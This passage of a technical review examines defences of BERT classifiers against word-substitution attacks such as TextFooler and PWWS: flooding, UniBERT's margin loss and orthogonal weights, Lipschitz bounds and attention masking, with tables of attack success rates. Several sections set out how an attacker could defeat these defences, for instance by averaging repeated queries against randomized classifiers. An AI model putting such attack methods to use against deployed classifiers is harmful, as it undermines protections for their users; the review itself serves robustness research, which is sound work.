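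|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 95.0 / 97.5 | 74.2 / 58.4 / 58.5 | 76.1 / 68.4 / 65.8 |
| AG News | 94.9 / 94.9 | 78.9 / 59.1 / 54.9 | 93.1 / 73.0 / 71.0 |
| SST-2 | 92.7 / 93.1 | 88.4 / 71.7 / 62.4 | 90.6 / 73.7 / 70.7 |
| QNLI | 90.6 / 91.8 | 94.2 / 72.9 / 69.3 | 96.1 / 72.4 / 71.2 |
| MRPC | 83.8 / 88.9 | 92.8 / 81.7 / 77.1 | 91.5 / 80.4 / 77.7 |

Flooding-X cut TextFooler's ASR by 21 points on average, about four times as much as label smoothing did in the study by Yang and colleagues, though the two studies used different settings. It also beat adversarial training in most comparisons and trained much faster. An epoch on SST-2 took 272 seconds with flooding, 260 with ordinary fine-tuning and 1,305 with PGD.

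The gap between the two versions of flooding is harder to believe. They differ only in how they choose the floor. If ordinary flooding's search in steps of 0.01 covered the right range, it must have tried a floor within 0.005 of the one Flooding-X used. Yet on SST-2, accuracy under TextFooler was 26.4% with ordinary flooding and 34.9% with Flooding-X. Variation between training runs may account for part of the difference, but the results include no measure of it.

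### Conflicting tests of flooding

Zhu and Rao (2023), in *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, could not reproduce the benefit. They trained BERT on SST-2 with three loss floors from the Flooding-X paper and attacked it with TextFooler.

| Floor | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after TextFooler | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.97% | 7.00% | 92.4% |
| 0.0125 | 91.82% | 4.93% | 94.6% |
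| 0.025 | 91.76% | 7.49% | 91.8% |
| 0.05 | 91.97% | 4.13% | 95.5% |

Zhu and Rao got mixed results when they added flooding to adversarial training. On SST-2, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 8.9% to 11.9% with the FreeLB method but fell from 14.6% to 11.2% with TAVAT. Wang and Lin report that Flooding-X consistently underperformed in their benchmark. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), which proposes removing the dominant direction from BERT's final word vectors, cites Zhu and Rao for the view that methods like flooding take little compute but bring limited gains.

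Training length may explain some of the disagreement. Flooding has no effect until the loss reaches the floor, and Liu and colleagues saw accuracy under attack rise steeply from the seventh epoch onwards, whereas Wang and Lin trained for only four epochs. But a defence that works only after long training at a precisely chosen floor is hard to rely on. The two independent tests are stronger evidence here than the original result.

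Liu and colleagues don't report confidence, and their floors are too low to limit it much, although researchers often describe flooding as a way to prevent overconfidence. If every text in a batch had the same loss, a floor of 0.05 would correspond to 95% confidence and a floor of 0.0125 to 99%. By comparison, label smoothing with $\alpha = 0.45$ in a two-class task is optimized at an ordinary loss of 0.25.

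*AdaFlood* (2023) explains that the original flooding method holds only the mean loss of a batch at the floor, while a later version, iFlood, applies the floor to each text separately. Suppose BERT gives the correct class a probability $p$ of 99.9% on three texts and 90% on a fourth. The mean loss is 0.027, which is below a floor of 0.05, so the next training step raises it. The gradient on each text's logit gap is proportional to $1-p$, which makes it 100 times as large for the fourth text as for the others. The step therefore worsens the least confident prediction and barely changes the other three.

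Zhu and Rao's training curves are consistent with this. When they combined flooding with adversarial training, higher floors led to lower accuracy on the training data, so errors on some texts were at least partly keeping BERT's mean loss up. A classifier can therefore satisfy the floor and remain very confident on most texts, including ones that an attacker has altered.

Liu and colleagues did not rerun their attacks on rescaled logits. TextFooler needed more queries after Flooding-X (150 per text on SST-2, compared with 112), but the increase may only reflect a disrupted search. They also don't report how many words were changed, so the share of successful attacks that changed only one word is unknown. Four of their five datasets have two classes, where only rounding could disrupt TextFooler's search. Fitting a temperature to the flooded classifier and repeating the attack would show whether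 this happened on those four, and would take little work.

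## Margin loss and orthogonal weights

Label smoothing and flooding both keep BERT from widening its logit gaps indefinitely, whereas UniBERT is trained to make those gaps large. In *Unitary Multi-Margin BERT for Robust Natural Language Processing*, Chang and Wang (2024) trained BERT with a loss that penalizes any gap below 100 between the correct class and every other class. They also forced many of BERT's weight matrices to be orthogonal, which stops those matrices from magnifying the difference between two inputs. These changes are meant to make attacks fail rather than to lower confidence on the errors that remain, and they probably raise that confidence.

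### The multi-margin loss

For a text whose correct class is $c$, the loss is

$$L = \sum_{j \neq c} \max\bigl(0,\ \varepsilon - (z_c - z_j)\bigr)$$

Here $z_c$ is the correct class's logit, $z_j$ is the logit of a wrong class, and $\varepsilon$ is the margin, which Chang and Wang set to 100. Suppose a favourable review gets logits of 60 for "favourable" and −10 for "unfavourable". The gap is 70, which is 30 short of the margin, so the loss is 30. If another favourable review gets 70 and −45, its gap of 115 exceeds the margin, so its loss is zero.

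The margin loss widens the gap with a gradient of constant size 1 until the gap reaches the margin of 100, where the gradient becomes zero. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient has already shrunk to 0.007 at a gap of 5.

Training widened the gap between the logits, as the loss was designed to do. Chang and Wang took 950 Yelp reviews that the classifiers got right and measured how far the logits lay from the decision boundary. The mean distance was 6.1 for BERT and 72.4 for UniBERT. With two classes, the gap is the distance times the square root of two, so the mean gaps were about 8.6 and 102.

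But as with training at a high temperature, wide gaps mean little by themselves, because a network can produce them by scaling up its final weights. Support vector machines, the older classifiers that made margins popular, avoid this by also penalizing large weights. UniBERT doesn't limit the size of the weights in its last two matrices.

Chang and Wang argue that simple scaling doesn't explain UniBERT's wider gaps. They divide the mean gap by the variance of the gaps and get 5.0 for BERT and 16.4 for UniBERT. This ratio doesn't cancel out scaling, because doubling all the logits would halve it. Dividing by the standard deviation does cancel it, and gives 5.6 and 34.5, which supports their conclusion more strongly than their own measure. Still, a loss that stops widening the gaps at 100 should make them cluster tightly, and both ratios measure that clustering rather than how far a synonym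 moves the logits.

### Matrices that preserve distance

A matrix $U$ of real numbers is orthogonal if $U^T U = I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. (Chang and Wang call their weights unitary, the more general term that also covers complex numbers.) Such a matrix rotates or reflects vectors without stretching them. If $x$ is a vector from the original text and $x'$ the matching vector from the altered one, then

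$$\lVert Ux - Ux' \rVert^2 = (x - x')^T U^T U (x - x') = \lVert x - x' \rVert^2$$

For example, the orthogonal matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) turns a difference of (1, 2) into (−1, 2), and both have a length of 2.24. An unconstrained matrix might have tripled that length. An orthogonal matrix can't shrink the difference either, so the attacker's change keeps its full size.

The idea came from *Unitary Neural Networks* (Chang, 2022), which used orthogonal weights in image classifiers to keep signals from growing or dying out across many layers. This made the usual normalization steps unnecessary.

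Ordinary training steps would soon destroy orthogonality, so Chang and Wang restore it after each one:

1. Factor the updated matrix as $W = QR$, where $Q$ is orthogonal and $R$ has only zeros below its diagonal.
2. Flip the sign of each column of $Q$ whose matching diagonal entry in $R$ is negative.
3. Overwrite $W$ with the result.

For a matrix with columns (0.9, 1.2) and (−0.2, 1.4), the factorization first shortens the first column to length 1, giving (0.6, 0.8). It then removes the part of the second column that points in the same direction, which leaves (−0.8, 0.6). The resulting matrix is orthogonal. Chang and Wang describe it as the closest orthogonal matrix to $W$, but the procedure keeps the first column's direction and changes only the second's, and a different factorization gives the closest one.

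They apply the constraint to the four square matrices in each layer's attention block (query, key, value and the dense matrix that follows them), which makes 48 matrices over 12 layers. The other 29 are free:

- two matrices in each layer that expand the vectors to 3,072 numbers and reduce them again (24 in total)
- three embedding matrices at the input
- the classifier and projection matrices at the output.

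The classifier matrix is also square, but Chang and Wang left it unconstrained to preserve accuracy on unaltered text. The 48 constrained matrices make up 62% of the matrices but hold only about 26% of the weights, because most of the unconstrained ones are larger.

### Why the constraint does not bound the network

The unconstrained matrices can stretch a difference by any factor. BERT also adds the input of each block to its output, which can double the difference between two texts even if the block preserves distances exactly. BERT has two such additions in each of its 12 layers, so 24 doublings could multiply a difference by nearly 17 million, before counting the effect of normalization. GELU, the nonlinear function in BERT's expanding layers, can also magnify a change by up to 13%.

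Attention is harder to control. It computes how much each word should draw on every other word by multiplying query vectors by key vectors, and changing a word changes both. Orthogonal matrices control the size of each vector, but the effect of changing one still grows with the size of the other. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, note that across all possible inputs, standard attention has no finite limit on how much it can magnify a change.

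Chang and Wang acknowledge that UniBERT is only partly orthogonal and rely on measurements instead. They used TextFooler to alter 1,000 AG News texts and compared each layer's output before and after. At layer 11, the mean cosine similarity was 0.77 for BERT and 0.96 for UniBERT. UniBERT's internal vectors moved less, but this may not be due to orthogonality. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of orthogonality from that of the margin loss. TextFooler's edits also depend on the classifier it attacks, so if it discarded most of its substitutions against UniBERT, the altered texts would be closer to the originals than those used against BERT.

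### Accuracy under attack

Chang and Wang attacked 1,000 test texts per dataset with PWWS, TextBugger and TextFooler, and ran each attack separately on each classifier. The table gives percentages for BERT and then UniBERT. The attack success rates (ASR) are calculated from the accuracies.

| Dataset | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy after TextFooler | TextFooler ASR | PWWS ASR | TextBugger ASR |
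|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 94.6 → 92.3 | 13.4 → 82.3 | 85.8 → 10.8 | 65.8 → 7.5 | 62.2 → 10.0 |
| SNLI | 90.1 → 86.6 | 3.8 → 17.7 | 95.8 → 79.6 | 98.3 → 75.2 | 95.6 → 78.4 |
| Yelp | 95.4 → 93.3 | 2.9 → 75.9 | 97.0 → 18.6 | 95.9 → 19.3 | 83.3 → 14.7 |

UniBERT was 2.1 to 3.5 points less accurate on unaltered text, but it cut TextFooler's attack success rate (ASR) on AG News and Yelp by more than 70 points, several times the reduction from label smoothing or flooding. On SNLI, ASR fell by only 16 points, and TextFooler still succeeded on four-fifths of the texts that UniBERT had classified correctly before the attack.

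UniBERT also scored higher under attack than the adversarially trained models in the study. On AG News, AMDA-Tmix, which trains on adversarial examples and on blends of training texts, kept 56.3% accuracy under TextFooler. The AMDA figures come from its own paper, so the attack settings may differ. The comparison with BERT is also imperfect, because Chang and Wang pre-trained UniBERT themselves on 11,000 books but downloaded BERT already pre-trained.

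They then tested the two changes separately on Yelp.

| Version | Accuracy before attack | After PWWS | After TextFooler | PWWS ASR | TextFooler ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 95.4% | 3.9% | 2.9% | 95.9% | 97.0% |
| Orthogonal weights only | 95.9% | 3.1% | 1.8% | 96.8% | 98.1% |
| Margin loss only | 82.9% | 63.0% | 54.8% | 24.0% | 33.9% |
| Both | 93.3% | 75.3% | 75.9% | 19.3% | 18.6% |

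Orthogonal weights alone gave no protection. The margin loss produced most of the fall in attack success rate but lowered ordinary accuracy by 12.5 points, a large drop on a dataset as easy as Yelp. Adding orthogonal weights recovered most of the lost accuracy.

Under PWWS, the orthogonal weights seem to help ordinary accuracy more than robustness. They raised post-attack accuracy by 12.3 points over the margin loss alone, but if the attack success rate had stayed at 24.0%, the higher starting accuracy would still have produced about 8 of those points. Under TextFooler, the higher starting accuracy explains only a third of the 21-point gain. Chang and Wang write that orthogonality usually lowers ordinary accuracy slightly, because an orthogonal matrix has only about half as many free parameters as an unconstrained one. In this test, orthogonality raised ordinary accuracy, both with and without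 the margin loss.

They explain the second row by arguing that an attacker with unlimited queries will find an adversarial example if the text lies near the boundary in any direction. They call their evaluation the toughest in the literature for the same reason. But even without a query limit, TextFooler goes through the words of a text only once, so its search isn't exhaustive and still depends on the signal that guides it.

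### What the attacker could see

UniBERT's wide gaps may have removed that signal. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probability of the correct class rounds to exactly 1 when the gap is above about 17. TextFooler would therefore discard a word change that cut UniBERT's gap from 102 to 60. BERT's typical gap of 8.6 corresponds to a probability of 0.9998, so changes in the gap can still show up in the probability.

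This is an inference from the size of the gaps, and it holds only if the attacks searched on probabilities. Chang and Wang used the TextAttack toolkit but don't specify whether the attacks used probabilities or raw logits. Raina and colleagues used the same toolkit, and near-total confidence disrupted the search in their experiments. It would not have disrupted a search on raw logits, so probabilities seem more likely here too.

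The AG News result also fits this explanation. TextFooler's ASR was 10.8% against UniBERT and 9.6% against the DeBERTa whose confidence Raina and colleagues had raised, where it probably found little beyond one-word changes. These rates are close, but the models and setups differ, so the agreement could be a coincidence. The SNLI result fits too, since SNLI's sentences are short and changing one word can easily alter how two of them relate. But it fits a real but small gain in robustness equally well.

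Chang and Wang don't describe any attack on rescaled logits or any hard-label attack. All three of their attacks rely on the classifier's scores. The simplest check would be to divide the logits by a temperature of about 30 and rerun TextFooler. An attacker without access to the logits could track the wrong class's probability instead. When the logits differ by 80, that probability is about $2 \times 10^{-35}$, which a 32-bit floating-point number can represent, although it rounds the other class's probability to 1.

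Rescaling might not reveal everything, because UniBERT's gaps on Yelp have a standard deviation of only about 3 around their mean of 102, so an easy review and a difficult one look nearly the same to an attacker at any temperature. As with label smoothing, a hard-label attack would be a useful second test. Chang and Wang say that a larger margin generally raises accuracy under attack and slightly lowers ordinary accuracy. But a larger margin would also hide more of the attacker's progress, so this trend isn't enough to tell whether the robustness is real.

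They don't report how many words the successful attacks changed, so ASR1 is unknown. SP-Attack could measure one-word robustness directly, but its word list would have to come from gradients of the logits, since a probability stuck at 1 gives no useful gradient.

The UniBERT paper also doesn't report confidence on errors, but we can estimate it roughly from the loss. An error with a gap of 5 in favour of the wrong class has a confidence of 99.3%. UniBERT's gaps are normally around 100, so an attack that flips the label by changing a word is unlikely to leave a gap as small as 5, and most errors will probably have a confidence of nearly 100%. UniBERT's raw probabilities would then be little help to a reviewer who checks the least confident predictions.

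A temperature could make the confidence scores more informative. At a temperature of 34, a correct prediction with a gap of 102 would have about 95% confidence, and an error with a gap of 20 would have 64%. This would help the reviewer only if errors have smaller gaps than correct predictions, which nobody has measured for UniBERT.

### Bounding the effect of a word change

A large logit gap would be much more useful with a bound on the whole network's Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which a function can magnify the distance between two inputs. If the logit gap had a Lipschitz constant of $K$, a text with a gap of 102 would keep its label under every change smaller than $102/K$, whatever search method the attacker used.

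Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, use a finer measure. Their growth bound matrix $M$ has an entry for every pair of one output and one input number, and each entry is an upper limit on how steeply that output can respond to that input. If the inputs change by $\delta$, then

$$|F_i(x + \delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|$$

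If the output can change by at most 2 per unit change in one input and 0.5 per unit change in another, then changing the inputs by 0.3 and −0.4 can move the output by at most 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. Bouri and Saoud add the sum of all such limits to the training loss, so that training lowers them. In one network, the sum fell from 96.5 to 45.3.

They derive the matrix for three kinds of network (LSTM, S4 and convolutional), none of which uses attention. In their experiment with BERT, they use it to turn the words into vectors and put one of these networks on top. On 500 IMDB reviews, accuracy before the attack was 92.1% both with and without the method. TextFooler reduced it to 90.6% with the method (an ASR of 1.6%) and to 10.3% for plain BERT (an ASR of 88.8%).

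That result is hard to explain with the bound. Replacing one word changes the vectors that BERT produces for all the other words, and nothing limits how far those vectors move before they reach the protected network. The results were good but less impressive when the words entered the protected network directly. An S4 network trained this way kept 52.6% accuracy under TextFooler on IMDB, and a convolutional network kept 76.3% under PWWS. Bouri and Saoud report no test on rescaled logits for the BERT version, so it is another candidate for that check.

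They also use the word "certified" loosely. They claim a certified robust accuracy of 84.3% on IMDB, 16.7 points above an older method called interval bound propagation, but both methods' accuracies were measured under PSO, a word-substitution attack. Surviving one attack doesn't certify robustness, because a certificate has to cover every allowed change. PWWS, an attack that takes its synonyms from a different source, reduced the same network's accuracy to 76.8%.

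Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, extend the method by also limiting curvature, which is how quickly the slopes themselves change. Their bound adds a second term to the sum above:

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}\,|\delta_j|\,|\delta_k|$$

The entries of $T$ bound the second derivatives. The paper presents this as a tighter guarantee, but the first sum already holds for changes of any size within the permitted inputs, so adding a positive term can only loosen the guarantee. Bounds on curvature would help if the first sum used the slopes at the original text instead of the worst-case slopes over all permitted inputs. Penalizing curvature may still improve training, even if it doesn't tighten the guarantee.

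Bouri and colleagues report 90.7% certified robust accuracy on Yahoo, a question-classification dataset, about 23.4 points higher than with growth bound matrices. In the 2025 study, no network exceeded 74.7% accuracy on Yahoo, even without an attack. Certified robust accuracy can't exceed accuracy without an attack, so the new figure must come from different data or a different way of measuring accuracy. The method covers only LSTM and convolutional networks, so it doesn't provide bounds for attention either.

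Newhouse and colleagues bounded how much a transformer, the type of network BERT belongs to, can magnify differences between inputs. To do this, they rebuilt most of its parts. Throughout training, they cap how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector. Adding a block's input to its output can double a difference even if the block itself doesn't magnify it, so they take a weighted average of the two instead. They also scale down the products inside attention, divide GELU by its steepest slope and remove layer normalization. The table shows results for networks with 145 million parameters that predict the next piece of web text.

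| Largest stretch allowed per matrix | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| 8 | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% |
| 16 | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% |
| Ordinary network | none | 39.4% |

The network's bound is the product of its layers' bounds, so even a modest bound per matrix becomes enormous for the whole network. The 39.5% network also needed four times as much training text as the ordinary one. An orthogonal matrix has a stretch of exactly 1, the same as the limit in the first row. UniBERT leaves three-quarters of its weights unconstrained, which avoids that row's loss of accuracy but gives up the guarantee.

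A bound of $10^{264}$ is useless as a guarantee, but it is a worst case that the network may never approach. On a large batch of text, the largest internal value in that network was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary one. Bounds computed for one text at a time can be much tighter. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes the narrower problem of proving that a transformer's answer stays the same for every input within a chosen distance of a given one. Such a proof covers a synonym attack only if the synonyms lie within that distance.

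Newhouse and colleagues attacked two small image classifiers but didn't test their transformers against word changes. Both classifiers were about 45% accurate on unaltered images, with Lipschitz bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. The one with the lower bound stayed accurate under larger alterations. It gave the correct class a lower average probability on unaltered images, but that probability fell slowly as the alterations grew, while the other network's dropped sharply. The two were also trained with different algorithms, which may explain part of the difference. Limiting sensitivity can evidently make a classifier less confident even on unaltered images, but the average probability of the correct class doesn't measure how confident either network was when it was wrong.

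## Smoothed and masked attention

BERT combines information from different words through attention, and UniBERT's orthogonal weights do not limit how far attention can magnify a change. Other researchers have tried to make attention harder to exploit by hiding parts of the calculation or reducing the contribution of any single word. They mainly wanted to reduce the number of successful attacks and gave little thought to confidence.

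### How one word can take over an average

BERT-base has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Each head gives every token (a word or piece of a word) a new vector, which is a weighted average of vectors from all the tokens in the text. The head computes a score for each pair of tokens and turns the scores into weights with a softmax. Replacing a word puts a new vector into the average and can also reduce the weights of the other words.

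Suppose each token in "gently funny film" contributes one number, and positive numbers support the label "favourable". In the average for "film", the three tokens have scores of 0, 2 and 1. An attacker replaces "gently" with "mildly", which has a score of 3.

| Text | First word (value × weight) | "funny" | "film" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "gently funny film" | 0 × 0.09 | 1 × 0.67 | 0 × 0.24 | 0.67 |
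| "mildly funny film" | −0.5 × 0.67 | 1 × 0.24 | 0 × 0.09 | −0.09 |
| "mildly funny film", original weights | −0.5 × 0.09 | 1 × 0.67 | 0 × 0.24 | 0.62 |

Most of the damage from "mildly" comes from its attention weight. Restoring the original weights brings the average nearly back to its earlier level, so the word's value does little damage by itself.

Shen, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Robustness of Transformer-based Large Language Models with Dynamic Attention*, tried the equivalent of the third row on real networks. They took adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong and that lined up with the original texts token for token, then forced the classifier to use the attention weights from the originals. With those weights, a fine-tuned BERT classified 91% of TextFooler's examples and 87% of PWWS's correctly.

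This doesn't prove that misdirected attention caused all those errors. The original weights depend on the original words, so they restore some information about the unaltered text. Many adversarial examples are also so fragile that almost any disturbance undoes them. In another of the study's tests, randomly switching off 10% of the network's internal values (dropout) corrected 53% of TextFooler's examples.

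### HackAttend

Liong, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Vulnerability of Self-Attention*, left the words alone and attacked the attention weights. Each head has a table of weights with one entry for every pair of tokens. Their method, HackAttend, hides some of these entries from the network:

1. Hide all the heads in one layer at a time, and rank the layers by how far the probability of the correct answer drops.
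2. Rank the heads within the top layer in the same way.
3. In the top head, use the gradient of the loss to find the 1% of entries that matter most, and hide them.
4. If the answer is still correct, go on to the next head, and then to the next layer.

The HackAttend paper's abstract gives a success rate of 98% with 1% of attention perturbed, but the results depend heavily on the task. A 15-token text has 225 attention entries per head, so HackAttend would hide about two of them.

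| Task | Accuracy before attack | HackAttend success rate | Success rate with random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReClor (logic questions) | 51.8% | 100% | 77.9% |
| HellaSWAG (scene endings) | 39.6% | 99.9% | 88.4% |
| DREAM (questions on dialogues) | 64.7% | 98.9% | 61.7% |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 93.9% | 27.4% | 0.6% |

The first three tasks are multiple-choice, and BERT isn't good at them. Many of its correct answers are probably close to guesses, since hiding entries at random changes most of them. SST-2 is the only ordinary classification task in the study. HackAttend failed on nearly three-quarters of its texts, although it could try every head in every layer. Liong and colleagues suggest that sentiment depends more on local keywords than on links between distant words.

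The 1% figure may also be too low. By the paper's count, HackAttend hid an average of 2,151 entries per affected table on ReClor, but 1% of the largest possible table (128 by 128) is 164. If the count combined the tables for all four answer options, that would explain only part of the difference.

Still, hiding about one entry per table on SST-2 changed 6.4% of the correct predictions. Liong and colleagues present HackAttend as a way to study BERT rather than as a practical attack, since an attacker would need access to the network's internals.

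### S-Attend

The defence from the same paper, S-Attend, hides attention entries at random during fine-tuning:

1. For each head, decide independently for every entry whether to hide it, with probability $\alpha$ (0.1, 0.2 or 0.5).
2. Compute the prediction and the usual loss without the hidden entries.
3. Update the weights, and draw new entries to hide for the next batch.

Different entries disappear each time, so the network can't rely on any one link between two words. Training needs no adversarial examples. Standard BERT fine-tuning already applies dropout to 10% of the attention weights, so S-Attend at $\alpha = 0.1$ should behave much like ordinary training.

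Liong and colleagues compared it with two forms of adversarial training, FreeLB and CreAT, on two of the multiple-choice tasks. The figures are accuracies on unaltered texts, examples from TextFooler and those from BERT-Attack.

| Training | ReClor: unaltered / TextFooler / BERT-Attack | DREAM: unaltered / TextFooler / BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.8 / 0.8 / 2.0 | 64.7 / 19.3 / 3.8 |
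| FreeLB | 50.4 / 50.2 / 49.6 | 65.1 / 56.2 / 55.1 |
| CreAT | 49.0 / 46.6 / 48.0 | 65.0 / 55.1 / 55.2 |
| S-Attend, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 48.6 / 47.4 / 47.8 | 63.2 / 54.2 / 52.8 |
| S-Attend, best $\alpha$ | 52.8 / 51.4 / 51.2 | 64.4 / 54.6 / 53.7 |

These results look implausibly good. FreeLB seems to make BERT almost immune to TextFooler on ReClor, but Zhu and Rao found that BERT trained with FreeLB was only 8.9% accurate under the same attack on SST-2. Liong and colleagues describe the attacked texts as augmented test sets, which suggests that they generated the texts once, against the ordinary BERT, and reused them for every other classifier. Attacking S-Attend directly might find many more texts that fool it.

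The experiments don't include a second ordinary BERT, fine-tuned separately, for comparison. When Shen and colleagues trained two models on the same Amazon reviews, only 41% of the adversarial examples TextFooler found for one fooled the other. So a second undefended BERT would probably have looked fairly robust on these test sets too.

HackAttend is a fairer test if Liong and colleagues reran it on each classifier, as they appear to have done. S-Attend made almost no difference when HackAttend hid 1% of entries. When HackAttend hid 0.1%, S-Attend lowered the attack's success rate from 99.6% to 87.1% on ReClor and from 91.2% to 85.1% on DREAM.

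### Dynamic attention

Shen and colleagues change attention when the classifier is in use, without retraining it. Their method, dynamic attention, rests on the idea that an attacker's words tend to draw a lot of attention. In each layer, it works as follows:

1. Add up the attention that each token receives from all tokens in all heads, leaving out BERT's special markers.
2. Draw a random whole number $m$ between 10% and 20% of the text's length.
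3. Multiply the weights on the $m$ most attended tokens by a factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1. For fine-tuned BERT, $\beta$ is 0, which masks those tokens completely.

Each layer has its own $m$, the number of tokens it masks, and this number can change each time the classifier runs. In a 36-token product review from the study, $m$ could range from 3 to 7. The attacker had changed "Great" to "Grande". Layer 22 masked seven tokens, including "Grande", and the classifier then labeled the review correctly.

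In the three-token example, masking the most attended token removes "mildly" and brings the average back up to 0.24, but in the original text it removes "funny" and leaves an average of zero. BERT limits this loss by adding each block's input to its output, so a masked token keeps its own vector. Accuracy on unaltered text stayed at 93% for Amazon reviews and fell by about 1.5 points on each of the toxic tweet and spam email datasets.

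Shen and colleagues tested three situations: the attacker queries the protected classifier directly, finds adversarial examples on a copy of it and submits them afterwards, or finds them on an unprotected copy. These are the results for a fine-tuned BERT on Amazon reviews.

| Attack | Unprotected, direct | Protected, direct | Examples from a protected copy | Examples from an unprotected copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
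| TextBugger | 38.1% | 41.9% | 34.9% | 38.4% |
| TextFooler | 47.5% | 52.9% | 24.8% | 33.5% |
| PWWS | 61.3% | 55.3% | 28.5% | 33.0% |

The last two columns give the share of successful examples that worked again when resubmitted. Under direct attack, dynamic attention made the classifier easier to fool with TextFooler and TextBugger, though TextFooler needed 651 queries per text instead of 379. Each query gets a new random draw, and the attack succeeds once it gets one confident wrong answer.

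The gains against transferred examples are large but hard to attribute to the changes in attention. One in three of the examples TextFooler made against the unprotected copy still worked, not far below the 41% that transferred between two ordinary models.

In direct attacks on the spam dataset, TextFooler's success rate fell from 44.0% to 16.0%. But plain dropout lowered it to 14.2%, so the randomness probably mattered more than the choice of which tokens to mask.

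Shen and colleagues say that dynamic attention adds no overhead when the model runs, but they give no timings. Summing and ranking the attention weights should take little time compared with the rest of the network. Nobody seems to have published an independent test of the method.

### Can an attacker average the randomness away?

The simplest way to attack a randomized classifier is to submit the same text repeatedly. Shen and colleagues submitted each example that TextFooler had generated from the unprotected copy ten times, and counted a success if any attempt worked. Compared with a single attempt, the success rate rose from 33.5% to 47.5% for dynamic attention and from 46.6% to 93.2% for dropout. If each attempt against dynamic attention had independently had a 33.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would have succeeded 98% of the time. The examples that dynamic attention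 misclassifies are therefore fairly consistent across attempts.

A more careful attacker would repeat each query during the search and average the results. In the film review from the first section, deleting "charming" lowers the probability of the correct class to 0.71, and deleting "funny" lowers it to 0.84. Suppose each result includes normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.10, about what Shen and colleagues measured for dynamic attention on adversarial texts. With one query per word, the attacker would rank the two words in the wrong order 18% of the time. Averaging ten queries per word would cut this to about 0.2%. The standard deviation on unaltered texts was only 0.027, so the attacker might not need to average early in the search.

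Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, reached the same conclusion about their defence, AdvFooler, which adds random noise to the input of every BERT layer. They chose a noise level that would lower ordinary accuracy only slightly. TextFooler's success rate fell from 60.9% to 45.9% on AG News and from 87.2% to 47.3% on IMDB, and the classifier took only 2.6% longer to run. In one news story, the noise made the attack rank "Yesterday" as more important than "Airlines".

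Hoang and colleagues model each word's noisy importance score as normally distributed around the original score, so averaging over many queries would come close to the score without the defence. They acknowledge this in their discussion of limitations but didn't test it. They used the same query limit as the 2021 benchmark by Li and colleagues. Ranking all 43 words of an average AG News story with ten queries each would use only about a fifth of that limit.

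A hard-label attack can expose a defence that only disrupts the search, but it is less useful here because the labels are random too. Hoang and colleagues ran one, and its success rate dropped from 38.1% to as low as 5.7%. They counted an example as a success only if it fooled the classifier in most of five new submissions. But a hard-label attack stops just past the decision boundary, where random noise can easily restore the correct label. An attacker who took a majority vote at each step could stop slightly earlier, with a text that the classifier gets wrong more reliably.

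An attacker who averaged out the randomness in dynamic attention would get the scores of an average masked classifier instead of the original one. That classifier might be harder to fool, but Shen and colleagues report that masking a fixed number of tokens increased the number of queries without lowering the success rate. If so, dynamic attention would offer little protection against averaging.

They did test two attacks designed for their method, but neither uses averaging. One required the altered text to keep nearly the same most-attended tokens, and the other required attention to be spread evenly. With the second requirement, TextFooler found adversarial examples for only 6.9% of texts, and 55% of those examples transferred to the protected classifier. The attack therefore succeeded on about 4% of all texts, compared with 16% for ordinary TextFooler.

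### Reducing the weight of outliers

Hou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ProTransformer*, change attention without adding randomness, so averaging gives an attacker no advantage. They start from the fact that a weighted average is the point $z$ with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances to the token vectors $v_j$. Squaring gives distant vectors a strong pull, so they replace the square with a penalty $\rho$ that grows more slowly:

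$$z = \arg\min_z \sum_j a_j\,\rho(\lVert v_j - z\rVert)$$

Here $a_j$ is the attention weight of token $j$. In their best version, the penalty stops growing once the distance exceeds a threshold $\gamma$. To find $z$, the method starts from the ordinary average and multiplies each attention weight by

$$w_j = \max\left(\frac{1}{\lVert v_j - z\rVert} - \frac{1}{\gamma},\ 0\right)$$

It then rescales the weights so they add up to one, takes a new average and repeats the process, three times by default. With $\gamma = 4$, the factor is 0.75 for a token at distance 1, 0.25 at distance 2 and zero at distance 4 or more.

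This limits the influence of a word whose vector is far from the others, but it doesn't help if that word already has most of the weight. In the example with "mildly", which has two-thirds of the weight, three rounds move the average from −0.09 to −0.43, which strengthens the attack. In a longer text with attention spread over many words, one altered word is more likely to be the outlier.

The results on AG News were still good, considering that Hou and colleagues put the new attention into a BERT they had already fine-tuned. In the table, "matched adversarial training" means training on examples from the same attack used in the test.

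| Classifier | Accuracy before attack | TextFooler ASR | PWWS ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 94.2% | 78.9% | 53.8% |
| FreeLB | 94.2% | 59.5% | 39.9% |
| Matched adversarial training | 94.1% | 54.8% | 32.5% |
| New attention | 93.2% | 57.7% | 39.2% |
| New attention and matched training | 94.0% | 38.9% | 25.7% |

Running time rose from 6.1 to 14.3 milliseconds per text. The gains also varied by model, and for RoBERTa, TextFooler's success rate fell only from 86.1% to 73.7%. Hou and colleagues don't describe an attack on rescaled logits. That test would be worth running because the new attention may change the size of the logits. Their method seems to be the most recent attention change with results on BERT classifiers, though newer ones may exist.

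### One-word changes

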